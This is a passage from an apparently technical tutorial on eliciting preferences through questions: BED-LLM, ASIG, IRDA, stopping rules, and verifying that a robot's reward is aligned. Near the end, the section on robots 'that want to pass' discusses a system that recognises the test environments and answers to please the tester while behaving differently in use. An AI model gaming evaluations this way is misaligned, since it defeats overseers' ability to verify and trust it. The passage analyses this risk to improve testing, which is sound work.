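3. **Propose questions.** The model reads the list of candidates and writes 15 questions that should split it into roughly equal groups.
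4. **Estimate the information gain.** The model gives the probability of each answer under each candidate, and the program puts these numbers into the information gain formula.
5. **Ask.** The program asks the best question and adds the answer to the history.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a game in which the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century:

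| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the target is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal has a very uncertain answer, but it would be almost as uncertain if the player knew who the man was, so the answer gives almost no information about his identity. Similarly, asking people for their favourite ice cream gets varied answers that don't help to recommend a film. Most earlier methods for language models assumed that the target determines the answer, so they scored questions by the first column alone. This makes the question about metal look nearly as good as the one about Europe.

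The program measures uncertainty over answers because there are only a few and the model can give each one a probability. A candidate may be a whole paragraph, and the probability of its exact wording is a poor measure of how likely the person is to have that taste. Choudhury and colleagues also tested a version that measures uncertainty over candidates. It found fewer targets and took 41 hours to play 100 games, compared with two and a half hours for BED-LLM.

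BED-LLM's update is cruder than Bayes' rule. In the coffee example, it would discard "laptop first" after the first answer and "cup first" after the second, whereas Bayes' rule leaves each with a probability of 8%. As with strict elimination, a single mistaken answer can remove the true candidate. Proposing that candidate again doesn't help, because the program checks every new candidate against all the earlier answers.

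### Why the conversation alone is not enough

Choudhury and colleagues found that simply putting the questions and answers in the prompt and asking the model what it now believes produces inconsistent and overconfident beliefs, and that both problems grow as the conversation gets longer. In one game, the answers established that the target was male and associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. In another, the researchers asked for a candidate 200 separate times after two answers, and most of the replies named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. BED-LLM therefore requests a list at once, so that the model can vary the candidates, and ignores the probabilities the model assigns to them.

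The researchers suggest two reasons for these failures. First, examples in a prompt often work by showing a model which familiar task to perform, but one person's answers are new facts that the model couldn't have learned in training. Second, good questions each cover something different, so the model has to combine many unrelated facts.

### Results on 20 Questions and films

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 72B. A language model also gave the answers. There were 100 targets in each category, and a game counted as a success if the program's best guess was right at the end. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models:

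| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 36% | 28% | 27% |
| Prompt asking the model to reason first | 44% | 41% | 34% |
| Question that splits the candidates most evenly | 75% | 52% | 40% |
| BED-LLM without discarding contradictions | 33% | 29% | 18% |
| BED-LLM with the model judging which question is best | 50% | 35% | 30% |
| BED-LLM | 86% | 74% | 52% |

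The reported average gain over a plain prompt is 37.4 percentage points, but the rates in this table differ by about 40. Without the step that discards contradictions, BED-LLM did no better than a plain prompt overall. Calculating the information gain also mattered, because the models were poor at judging it themselves. BED-LLM kept its lead when a different model answered the questions. It took about six times as long as plain prompting.

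The second test was about film preferences. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model turn the film ratings of each of 200 real people into a paragraph describing that person's taste. A language model then answered questions as if it had that taste. The program asked five multiple-choice questions, each with four specific options and "none of the above", so it could get at most 11.6 bits of information from the answers. After each answer, the program recommended ten films, and the answering model rated them from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted the paragraph.

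BED-LLM's recommendations got higher average ratings than those from a plain prompt, most clearly when the questions and answers came from different model families. Plain prompting was more competitive here than in 20 Questions, and choosing the question with the most uncertain answer did no better than plain prompting. A language model gave the ratings, judging how well the films matched a written profile. The test didn't check the recommendations against what the 200 people had enjoyed.

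*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) applies the same idea to shopping. The candidates are products that the program can list, so only the questions are open-ended. A language model proposes questions, and the program asks the one with the highest information gain. This method raised the chance of finding the product the customer wanted.

### Whether newer models still need the extra program

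BED-LLM's designers built it because they didn't trust a language model to update its own beliefs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026) tests whether that distrust is still justified. Its main tests use Qwen2.5 32B, Phi-4, two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6 35B, and some also use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They first checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026 and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because any close below $140 is also below $150. Such contradictions were common across conversations, but within a single conversation they appeared in only three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30 test cases and one of Gemma 4 31B's.

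In the next test, the model had to identify an invented protein from measurements, and the prompt contained every number needed to calculate the exact probabilities with Bayes' rule. When the models answered without reasoning first, the probability they assigned to the right protein fell more than 30 percentage points below that of an exact Bayesian player. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two leading proteins were 97% and 3%. Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36% without reasoning, and exactly the correct numbers when it reasoned first.

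A harder version required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but could not run code, so it made up a result and gave one protein 85% when the correct figure was 26%. With access to Python, it wrote a correct simulation and gave 27%.

Filbry and colleagues then returned to guessing animals and compared BED-LLM with a single prompt. The prompt told a reasoning model to list up to ten possible animals, write up to ten questions, work out the information gain of each question and ask the best one. The two Gemma 4 models and Qwen3.6 did about as well with this prompt as with BED-LLM, and sometimes better. The separate program therefore seems to matter much less for these models than for those Choudhury and colleagues tested. The procedure may still matter, since the prompt includes BED-LLM's steps.

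Animals have fixed, well-known properties, so this result may not carry over to personal tastes. In 20 Questions, the researchers also measured consistency against the model's own answer probabilities, and a model can be consistent but wrong. None of the studies in this section tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Newer models also have trouble judging how much they still need to ask. Zitnik Lab tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash on problems with several missing facts. In logic puzzles that lacked two facts, the models underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Across the tasks, they often answered before they had enough information. The models solved the logic puzzles when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so their failures on those puzzles came from asking too little.

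### Training a model to ask well

Calculating the information gain on every turn is slow. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, do the calculation during training instead. Their method, ASIG, has the model play eight continuations of the same unfinished game and scores each one in two ways:

- The next question earns its information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM.
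- Over three questions, naming the target earns 5 points and every other question costs 1.

Training then makes the model more likely to write the questions in the better-scoring continuations. The researchers left out the information gain for the first half of training because the model rarely made a specific guess at first. Once trained, the model writes its next question directly.

They trained two Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 targets from 20 categories and tested them on two new categories:

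| Model and category | Before training | After ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

In one game, the target was a honey bee. The untrained 14B model's early questions established that the animal was a herbivore, lived in groups and was smaller than a car. It used its remaining questions on deer, pigs, elephants, rhinoceroses and other mammals. The trained model asked early whether the animal was a mammal, established that it had wings, and named the bee on its eleventh question.

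Training more than doubled the small model's success rate but helped the larger one only a little. The trained models were as fast as the untrained ones, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. These success rates are much lower than those Choudhury and colleagues reported, partly because the player here had to name the target in one of its 20 questions. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test the two rewards separately, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from rewarding information gain. They haven't yet tried the method on reasoning models.

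The 7B ASIG model also did slightly better on a new task, unlike the distilled Bayesian players of Li and colleagues. The task was a medical benchmark in which the model questions a simulated patient before choosing an answer. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and it committed to a wrong answer in 33.4% of cases, down from 36.1%. The 14B model's accuracy stayed the same, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often.

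### When people have not yet formed a preference

20 Questions has a right answer from the start. Someone asked whether a robot is behaving respectfully may not have decided what that means. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system for this case, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). Their main example is a game in which four agents each own an orchard, and the person judges whether one of them treats the others with respect:

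1. The program sorts a large pool of trajectories into groups and shows the person a typical one from each.
2. The person says whether the agent was respectful and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others to consider.
4. The person replies, and can go back and revise the earlier explanations.
5. The program finds the trajectory whose label the model is least sure about and asks for one more explanation. It can repeat this until the uncertainty is low.

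*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) gives a sample message for step 3. In it, the model guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and suggests also considering whether the agent picks up garbage or steals apples.

The finished reward function is the language model with the whole conversation in its prompt, and it labels each new trajectory as respectful or not. IRDA therefore relies on the kind of belief that Choudhury and colleagues found unreliable. Step 5 also selects cases only by how uncertain the label is, so it may pick one that would be unclear even with a perfect understanding of the person.

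In the first study, 21 people defined respectful behaviour. In the second, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas. Afterwards, everyone labelled 50 scenarios, which the researchers used to train and test the alternatives:

| Method | Examples per person (study 1 / study 2) | Accuracy, respect | Accuracy, car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 4 / 6 | 68% | 65% |
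| Same examples, without the reflective dialogue | 4 / 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person | 30 / 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One small neural network for everyone | 30 / 30 | 48% | 77% |

The reflective dialogue improved accuracy in both studies (p = 0.002 and p = 0.05). IRDA did best on respect, where participants disagreed most. Participants used 12 different features between them, and only one pair relied on the same set. On the car dilemmas, both neural networks were clearly better than IRDA.

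IRDA needs fewer examples, but it doesn't save time. The dialogue took about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed people labelled scenarios, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study and seven in the second. For the car dilemmas, labelling was quicker and more accurate.

In interviews, several people said that the examples and the model's suggestions changed their definition of respect. Some started with a simple rule about staying in one's own orchard and later added other considerations. Others kept their original view. Seven of the 21 people revised their explanations, compared with one of the nine in the second study.

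We can't tell from the studies how much of the improvement came from people thinking more clearly. The dialogue also gave the model more information about each person, which would help even if nobody changed their mind. Because people labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, a suggestion that changed someone's definition would also have changed the labels used to score the system. IRDA would then be scored on predicting a preference it had helped to create.

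### Missing candidates and easy users

A language model can suggest candidates that the designer forgot. In the earlier example, the person cared only about the noise of the robot's motors. If asked what might bother someone about a robot arm, a language model could well suggest noise. The program could then ask the person about noise directly instead of inferring the preference from dozens of comparisons.

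The program can only find candidates that the model proposes. Bayes' rule can't assign probability to a candidate missing from the first list, so Filbry and colleagues add new ones on every turn, as BED-LLM does. This helps only if the model eventually writes the right one, and the repeated suggestions of van Gogh show how strongly a model can favour familiar options. The right candidate is probably most often missed for people with unusual tastes. The failure is also harder to notice than in 20 Questions, where a wrong guess is obvious. A roughly accurate description of someone's taste can agree with all their answers and still leave out what matters most to them.

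The other weakness is that the tests of BED-LLM and ASIG used language models to give the answers, and people may be harder to question. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and rarely objected to mistakes. Service programs succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators. GPT-5 scored 72.4, while the less capable Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

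Designers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made programs look more successful than they were with real users in the United States on moderately difficult tasks, and less successful on the hardest ones. The missing uncertainty is especially worrying for a program that chooses questions. If a simulated user gives a clear answer to a question that would confuse real people, the program will overestimate how much it can learn by asking it.

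## Deciding when to stop and checking the result

A program that overestimates how much it learns from each answer may stop asking too soon. We can compare four common stopping rules by continuing the coffee task after its second answer, when the belief is 61% for "person first", 23% for "all equal" and 8% for each of the other two candidates. The most informative comparison is now path A against path D. The person picks D, which changes the belief to 80% for "person first", 14% for "all equal", 3% for "laptop first" and 2% for "cup first". The robot plans to take path B.

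| Stopping rule | After two answers | After the third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after ten questions | Continue | Continue |
| Stop when 95% sure that path B loses at most 0.2 points | Continue (92% sure) | Stop (97% sure) |
| Stop when no question provides more than its cost of 0.15 bits | Continue (best question: 0.21 bits) | Stop (best question: 0.13 bits) |
| Stop when all remaining candidates recommend the same path | Continue | Continue |

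### A fixed budget

The simplest rule is a fixed budget of questions, which suits people who have agreed to answer a certain number. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, judge a program with a fixed budget only by the regret of its final policy. Because earlier mistakes don't count, the program can show the person bad behaviour whenever the answer would be useful.

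The drawback of a fixed budget is that some people's preferences are harder to learn than others', so ten questions may waste one person's time and leave the program uncertain about another's preferences. A budget therefore works best as an upper limit, combined with a rule that can stop the questions earlier. *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints* (2019) describes a program that looks for an office worker's favourite temperature. It stops after ten questions, or earlier if the expected gain has stayed below 0.01 for three rounds and the recommended temperature has settled.

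### A small enough loss

The second rule in the table stops the search once the planned behaviour is probably good enough. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version for robots that learn from demonstrations. It needs only samples from a belief, so it works for comparisons too. Because the scale of a reward is arbitrary, they measure regret relative to random behaviour:

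normalised regret = (best possible reward − reward of the robot's policy) / (best possible reward − reward of a random policy)

The program computes this number for every sampled reward and sorts the results. It stops when the 95th percentile is below the designer's limit. To allow for sampling error, it compares a slightly higher value with the limit, about the 961st of 1,000 instead of the 950th.

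Whether the robot can stop asking questions depends on which behaviour it plans. After the third answer in the coffee task, paths B and D have almost the same expected reward. But D has just over a 5% chance of losing more than 1 point, so a robot that planned to take D would have to keep asking.

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks. The first stopped when the policy had stayed the same for several demonstrations in a row. It was much less accurate about when the robot was good enough, because a policy can also stay the same when the demonstrations repeat the same information. The second stopped when the policy matched a set of held-out demonstrations. Their rule was about as accurate as this one and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations in the two tasks with discrete states.

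In a study with 11 people, the new rule needed demonstrations in 22% of the states of a grid world, compared with 45% and 64% for the simpler rules. In a driving task, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. People's ratings of the resulting behaviour did not differ significantly, so the study is evidence that the new rule saves effort, but not that it improves quality.

### No question worth its cost

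*Asking Easy Questions* subtracts a cost from the information gain of each question and stops when even the best question has a negative result:

stop if the maximum over all queries Q of [information gain(Q) − cost(Q)] is below 0

Suppose a designer is willing to use 100 seconds of the person's time to gain one bit, and each question takes 15 seconds. A question is then worth asking only if it would provide more than 0.15 bits. After two answers in the coffee task, comparing A with D would provide 0.21 bits, so the program asks. Once the person has picked D, the best next question would provide 0.13 bits, so the program stops. If the person had unexpectedly picked A, the best next question would have provided 0.20 bits, and the program would have continued.

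Few designers know how many bits of information would justify asking another question. In the original experiments, the researchers set the cost by simulating 100 users with known rewards. They recorded the cost that would have ended each search when the estimated weights stopped improving, then applied the average cost to 100 new simulated users. On average, the program stopped close to the best point, but this procedure tunes the cost to the simulation.

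The researchers also present a proof that this rule is optimal. However, the proof relies on diminishing returns, which information gain doesn't always have when questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose one candidate has a probability of 90% and 1,024 others share the remaining 10% equally. The answers are error-free, and each question costs 0.6 bits. The best first question, whether the leading candidate is right, provides only 0.47 bits, so the rule stops immediately. But if the answer is "no", ten more questions can identify the right candidate at one bit each. On average, this plan provides 1.47 bits and uses two questions, which cost 1.2 bits. The rule is a reasonable shortcut, but it can stop too early when an unlikely answer would make later questions more informative.

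### When all candidates recommend the same behaviour

The fourth rule can end a search while many candidates remain. For example, in the game with hidden weights, 85 of the 100 possible pairs of weights favour film X over film Y. The program asks the person to compare two other films, P and Q. P scores 0.2 higher on the first attribute and 0.1 lower on the second, so the person prefers P if the first weight is more than half the second.

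If the person picks P, 70 pairs of weights remain. X scores higher than Y under all of them, because that only requires the first weight to be more than a fifth of the second. The program can stop after one question, although it would need another 6.1 bits to identify the weights. If the person picks Q, 25 pairs remain. Some of them score X higher and others score Y higher, so the program has to continue. If the true weights are one of the other five pairs, P and Q have the same score and the person would answer "no preference".

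In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) apply this rule to problems where several decisions may be acceptable. Each decision has a decision region, which is the set of candidates for which that decision is acceptable. Their method chooses questions that separate candidates with no acceptable decision in common, and stops asking when one region contains every remaining candidate.

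The test used 1,682 films grouped into eight overlapping clusters, and any film from the right cluster was good enough. The method needed 6.7 questions on average, compared with 8.5 for choosing questions that halved the candidates, with the same stopping rule. Identifying one exact film would take at least 10.7 questions on average if all films were equally likely.

These results assume error-free answers. With noisy answers, Bayes' rule never reduces a candidate's probability to zero, so this stopping rule never ends the search in the coffee task. The designer can instead require a 95% probability that one decision is acceptable, which turns the stopping rule into the limit on regret described above.

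### Checking the learned reward

All of these rules except the fixed budget rely on the program's belief. If the person cares about motor noise and no feature measures it, the program can still become almost certain of "person first" and stop. Poor data can have the same effect. When Trinh and colleagues made some demonstrations suboptimal, their robot wrongly declared itself ready in fewer than 5% of cases as long as no more than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and more often above that level. The designer therefore needs to check the result against evidence that the program did not use to form its belief.

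The most direct way to check the learned reward is to test it on held-out comparisons. The program asks perhaps 50 randomly chosen questions and never uses the answers to update its belief. The questions should be random because an active program picks questions whose answers are hard for it to predict. With 50 answers, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a bad reward but not to choose between two similar ones. A designer who keeps adjusting the program until it predicts these answers well needs a new set for the final check.

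Repeated questions show how accurate any program could be for this person. If a is the share of repeated questions that get the same answer, and errors are equally likely on every question, then:

highest possible accuracy = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

If someone gives the same answer 68% of the time when asked a question again, the program can predict at most 80% of their answers, so 78% accuracy on the held-out answers would be excellent. If they repeat 98% of their answers, the limit is 99%, and 78% would mean that the program is missing something.

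The held-out answers can also reveal poor calibration. If the predictions that the program makes with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, its estimate of regret is probably too low, and it may have stopped too early.

Before involving people, the designer can run the whole program with a simulated answerer and check whether the program recovers the hidden rewards. In 100 runs, the program's 90% interval for a weight should contain the true value about 90 times. Fewer than about 84 would suggest an error in the code or the sampling. The designer can then make the simulated answerer err more often, or use a feature that the program lacks, and see whether the other checks detect the problem.

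Finally, the robot should plan in environments that the questions didn't cover. In the room with paths E and F, the robot favours E after the third answer, but there is a 20% chance that F is better, in which case choosing E would lose at least 1.2 points. The robot therefore needs to ask more questions for this room, even though it had asked enough for the original one.

### Value Alignment Verification

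The checks so far require access to the learning program. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, consider a tester who has only the finished robot. They want something like a driving test: a short, fixed set of questions that any robot can take. The tester doesn't need to learn the robot's reward, only whether its behaviour is good enough. They call a robot with policy π′ ε-aligned if, from every state s:

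V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε

Here V*(s) is the highest value obtainable from s under the tester's reward, and V^π′(s) is what the robot's policy obtains.

Their main results assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning it always takes the best action under some reward function of its own. For exact tests in a single environment, they also assume that this reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows.

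The coffee task shows how a few questions can then be enough. Suppose the tester's reward is "person first", so the robot should take path D. It will do so if its own weights w′ satisfy three conditions:

w′ · (D − A) > 0, w′ · (D − B) > 0 and w′ · (D − C) > 0

where each letter stands for the features of that path. The tester could ask whether the robot prefers D to each of the other paths. If none of its weights is negative, the third condition follows from the first two, so two questions are enough. Brown and colleagues do the same for every state of an environment, with one condition for each pair of a best action and a worse one, and remove the redundant conditions by linear programming. In a small grid world with an island surrounded by water, two comparisons were enough. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather walk on land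 than enter the water.

### Two environments for a rational robot

Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who can build any environment needs only two to check a rational robot in every environment with the same states and reward. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of features, but the tester has to see the robot's complete policy in both environments. The test works as follows:

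1. The tester rescales their own reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.
2. In every other state, the robot can either stay there forever or take a gamble. The gamble leads to the best state with probability α and to the worst with probability 1 − α.
3. In the first environment, α is slightly below the state's value to the tester, and the robot should stay.
4. In the second environment, α is slightly above that value, and the robot should gamble.

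Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to the tester. If a robot refuses to trade this state for a 55% chance of the best state but accepts a 65% chance, it must value the state between 0.55 and 0.65 on its own rescaled reward. If the robot passes this test for every state, its rescaled reward is within 0.05 of the tester's in every state.

The margin follows from the permitted loss ε and the discount factor γ:

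margin = ε(1 − γ)/2

An error of this size at every step can make the best policy look at most ε/2 worse in total and another policy look at most ε/2 better, so the robot loses at most ε by following its own reward. With γ = 0.9, a margin of 0.05 guarantees a loss of at most 1 when the highest possible value is 10.

Two is the number of environments, not the number of answers. With 1,000 states, the two policies contain 1,996 relevant choices. By comparison, learning the robot's reward this way takes a number of environments that grows logarithmically with both the number of states and the precision.

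The proof also has to exclude a robot that values all states equally, because the proof divides by the range of the robot's reward, which would be zero. Such a robot is rational whatever it does, so it could pass both tests by luck and then behave arbitrarily elsewhere.

### Robots that are not rational, or that want to pass

The theorem works because the two policies reveal the robot's reward, and a rational robot's reward determines what it will do in every other environment. If the robot doesn't follow one consistent reward, we can't be certain how it will behave in a third environment from its behaviour in the two test environments. Even in a single environment, Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can guarantee exact alignment if the policy may be random. For example, a robot that takes a wrong action 1% of the time in some state has a 37% chance of passing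 all 100 checks in that state.

A robot could also pass the test by answering to please the tester. Such a robot may be perfectly rational, but its reward includes passing the test, and the theorem assumes a reward that depends only on the states the tester has described. If it can predict the right answers, passing shows that it knows what the tester wants, but not that it will act accordingly. The two constructed environments would be easy to recognise because they contain only gambles. Unannounced checks of the robot's ordinary behaviour would be harder to exploit, but they would provide only statistical evidence.

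### Approximate tests

For robots that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the states to check. They generated 50 robots with random rewards for each of many grid worlds. Checking the states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward took many redundant questions, and larger grids required more questions even when the reward function was no more complicated. Checking states along trajectories designed to teach the reward was almost perfectly accurate. Checking only the states behind the non-redundant conditions took fewer questions but let more bad robots pass.

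They also built tests for people who can't write down their reward. A program learns the person's preferences by asking questions, then turns the answers into a test for the robot. It removes duplicate questions, questions where the estimated difference in reward is below ε, and questions that others make redundant. To pass, the robot must agree with the person on every remaining question.

In a driving simulation with simulated people, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed just six of the original 100 questions. Using more than 50 of a simulated person's answers improved accuracy very little. But the researchers counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a larger set of similar questions, so these results don't directly measure how well the car would drive.

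In a pilot that used the researchers' own preferences, the tests were at most 72% accurate on a set of rewards chosen so that about half were aligned. The researchers judged each reward by looking at one trajectory it produced, which could miss bad behaviour in unusual situations. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that such tests work with people.

A test can also be too strict. If a robot has to choose between two bad trajectories, it may fail because of a preference that would never affect its behaviour. When the researchers added many randomly generated questions, almost no reward function passed.

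### What to do when a check fails

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The program doesn't recover known rewards from a simulated answerer | An error in the code, poor sampling, or features that always change together | Compare the program with a hand calculation for four candidates, then try more varied trajectories |
| Recovery works in simulation but not with people | A wrong answer model or a missing feature | Estimate the error rate from repeated questions and ask people what mattered |
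| The belief is narrow, but held-out predictions are poor | No candidate fits the person, or an early mistake had too much influence | Add a slip rate and a "none of the above" candidate, then look for missing features |
| People often reverse their own answers | The options are too similar or unclear, or people have no settled preference | Allow "about equal", show clearer differences, and test other wordings |
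| More answers hardly change the belief | The remaining rewards are compatible, or the pool of questions is too small | Stop if the remaining candidates behave alike; otherwise create new trajectories |
| Predictions are good, but the robot behaves badly | The planner fails, or it exploits situations that no question covered | Test the planner with a known reward, then ask people about the behaviour it produces |
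| The robot does well in the original environment but not in a new one | The questions settled only the original decision | Ask about trajectories from the new environment |
| The robot passes a test but behaves differently in use | It recognises the test, or it doesn't follow one consistent reward | Check ordinary behaviour at random, and don't rely on the two-environment guarantee |
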